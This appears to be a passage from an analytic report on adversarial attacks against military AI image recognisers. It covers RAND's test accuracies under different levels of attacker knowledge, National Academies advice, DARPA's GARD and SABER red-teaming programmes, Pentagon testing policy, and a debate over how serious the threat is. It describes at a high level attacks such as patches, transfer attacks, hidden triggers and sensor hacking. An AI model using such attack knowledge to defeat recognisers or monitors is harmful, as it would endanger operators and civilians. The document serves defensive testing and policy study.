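A commander may want a single number that allows for uncertainty about what the opponent knows. One option is the expected accuracy, calculated by multiplying the accuracy at each level of opponent knowledge by the probability of that level and adding the results.

RAND's graded test supplies the accuracies: 8% against full knowledge, 16% against an attacker with only the training data and 18% against one with neither the model nor the data. The odds here are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the opponent has full knowledge, a 30% chance that it has only the data and a 60% chance that it has nothing. The expected accuracy under attack is

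0.10 × 8% + 0.30 × 16% + 0.60 × 18% = 16.4%

If the defender could guarantee that the opponent knew nothing, the figure would rise to 18%, a gain of only 1.6 percentage points for a model that scored 73% before the attack. Different odds would not change the result much, since the average must lie between 8% and 18%.

The result is very different for a model on which attacks transfer badly. Such a recogniser might keep 8% accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge, 50% against one with the data and 70% against one with nothing. With the same odds, its expected accuracy would be 57.8%, and perfect secrecy would add 12.2 points.

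RAND's 16.4% figure comes from a small network, tiny photographs and a one-step attack on the image file, so it cannot be used as an estimate of a real system's accuracy. Realistic odds are also hard to obtain, because they depend on what the opponent captures, buys or steals, and they change during a war.

An average also doesn't show whether failures will happen together. If every drone of one type carries the same weights, a 10% chance that the attacker has full knowledge is a 10% chance that all of those drones face a well-informed attacker, not just a tenth of them. Test reports should therefore give the accuracy at each level of attacker knowledge. Intelligence staff can then estimate how likely each level is and revise those estimates when a drone goes missing.

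The expected accuracy also assumes that the opponent attacks every image. If it attacked only 5% of them, RAND's model would score

0.95 × 73% + 0.05 × 16.4% = 70.2%

overall. That looks like a minor loss, unless the 5% are the images that show the vehicles the mission is looking for.

### What the National Academies told the Air Force

The National Academies' committee put ordinary computer security first because it thought the most likely attacks would come through access to the data, the model or the surrounding software. It recommended that the Air Force apply the Pentagon's "zero trust" strategy to all its AI systems. Under zero trust, a network keeps checking the identity and permissions of every user, device and program, including those already inside it.

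The committee criticised existing research on attacks for assuming unimpeded access to the model, which an opponent was unlikely to get in a deployed Air Force system. It considered the usual benchmark images inadequate for simulating operational attacks and warned that defences designed for known attacks are not effective against new ones. It wanted the Air Force to fund research on how much ordinary performance a model loses when it is made more robust, under operational conditions and against both known and novel attacks.

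The finding about access is too sweeping. None of the 164 attacks that Suya and colleagues classified needs the weights. National Academies committee members also acknowledged in the same chapter that an attack built on a more accessible model may transfer to the real one. A test that covered only opponents who had broken into the network would miss this possibility.

The committee proposed that red teams, testers who play the enemy, work on two scenarios. In one, the opponent never breaches the Air Force's computer security and relies on camouflage, concealment and denial. In the other, the opponent tries to break in and then uses various attacks on the AI.

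Since testers can't try every hidden trigger that an opponent might have planted in a model, the committee also suggested that they simulate an attack that makes the model fail and check that the monitoring software detects the failure. The committee also found that little was known about how attacks affect people and AI working together. Measuring this requires a test with operators using the model, because the model's accuracy alone does not show whether a person would catch its mistakes.

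### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) was a DARPA programme to develop defences against broad categories of attack and test them in realistic scenarios. According to DARPA, existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and the usual measures of robustness were often too simple to be relevant to security. GARD's researchers released a virtual test platform called Armory, a toolbox, a benchmark dataset and training materials. DefenseScoop (2024) reported in March that GARD was due to wind down that fiscal year and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of its tools.

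A newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concentrates on attacking complete systems. DARPA states on its *SABER* page that researchers have not demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told DARPA's news service that there is no well-developed capability to assess AI systems already in the field. SABER is meant to provide one through a red team that tests autonomous ground vehicles and drones likely to enter service within one to three years.

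DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets out plans that closely match the test described above. Each field exercise is to last at least seven days. The red team will work with white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, so DARPA can compare how much each level helps an attacker. DARPA used "hidden-box" when answering a question about "no box" access, so the term presumably means that the team can't even query the system. Having a separate term for this case avoids the confusion over what "black-box" means.

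The red team may print a patch, hack a sensor or use electronic warfare, but it has to gain access as well as cause the error. It must also consider vehicles with several sensors. DARPA will judge the team by how far it degrades the system and its human supervisor's decisions, and will also count the computing power the team uses. Assessing the supervisor's decisions covers the human side that the National Academies' committee found neglected.

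SABER's scope does not include making the tested systems more robust, but the red team will share its findings with the people who run them. Outsiders may learn little, because participants in the field exercises need at least a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, but no results from the exercises appear to be public.

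### US rules on testing autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's core policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. For weapons under its oversight, the Pentagon's operational test office must evaluate whether testing took place in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The directive covers an attack drone with its own recogniser, but it is less clear whether it covers software that only labels images for an analyst.

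The policy is under revision. On 5 June 2026, the president ordered the Pentagon, in a memorandum (NSPM-11), to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (DefenseScoop, 2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, how it would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. The deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text may no longer apply.

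Congress has also taken up the subject. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported one committee's approval of new rules in July. A separate provision, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires notification when the Pentagon waives the directive.

### How serious is the threat?

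Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, partly because simpler methods often work better. In their clearest comparison, software that identified Mandarin speakers in sound recordings was right 82% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70% under a computed Carlini-Wagner attack, but to 56% with added static and 32% with a lower sampling rate.

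The comparison is unfair to the computed attack because the researchers designed it to fool transcription software and then scored it on a different task, speaker identification. They found that it could succeed every time on transcription. But it needed full knowledge of the model and did not work reliably over the air, so their point about practicality still holds.

A more serious limitation is that RAND studied only hiding. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for later, citing limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. A decoy mainly wastes analysts' time when they check every detection, but if a drone chooses its own target, a decoy could lead to the loss of the drone or, worse, send it towards civilians. RAND's best reply is that armies can use decoys without any adversarial pattern, and a convincing dummy tank requires no knowledge of the network.

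Smith and Ingram think cyberattacks are often more practical than gradient-based ones, "assuming cyber access". Truck crews have no such access and may only be able to use paint. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder with access could alter images faintly to avoid discovery. But an intruder deep enough in the system could delete boxes from the detector's output, which requires no gradient. Smith and Ingram cite the RAND study when they argue that academic attacks may fail in practice, so their paper and that study should not count as fully independent evidence.

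Van Lier and colleagues agree that a white-box attack on a military system is unlikely to succeed, because the attacker would have to get past encryption, access controls and physical security. But they think such an attack is attractive to an opponent because its possible consequences are severe.

RAND proposes responding quickly, since retraining a model against one known attack is often trivial. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) are more pessimistic in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on an expert workshop, warning that a fix may require expensive retraining, may lower ordinary performance and may not be possible at all. Andrew Lohn co-wrote both reports, and they can be reconciled because retraining can stop a particular pattern while leaving the model open to new ones.

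The lack of known battlefield cases does not settle how large the threat is. Musser and colleagues noted that most attacks had taken place in research settings, but the workshop's participants still expected the risk to grow. DARPA treats the lack of cases as a reason to start testing. Carol Kuntz of CSIS argued in June 2025 that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how robust its models will be. The lack of tools is not evidence that the threat is either large or small.

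Testers could settle part of the dispute with the model weights from a captured attack drone and a few dozen flights at the low altitudes where it strikes.
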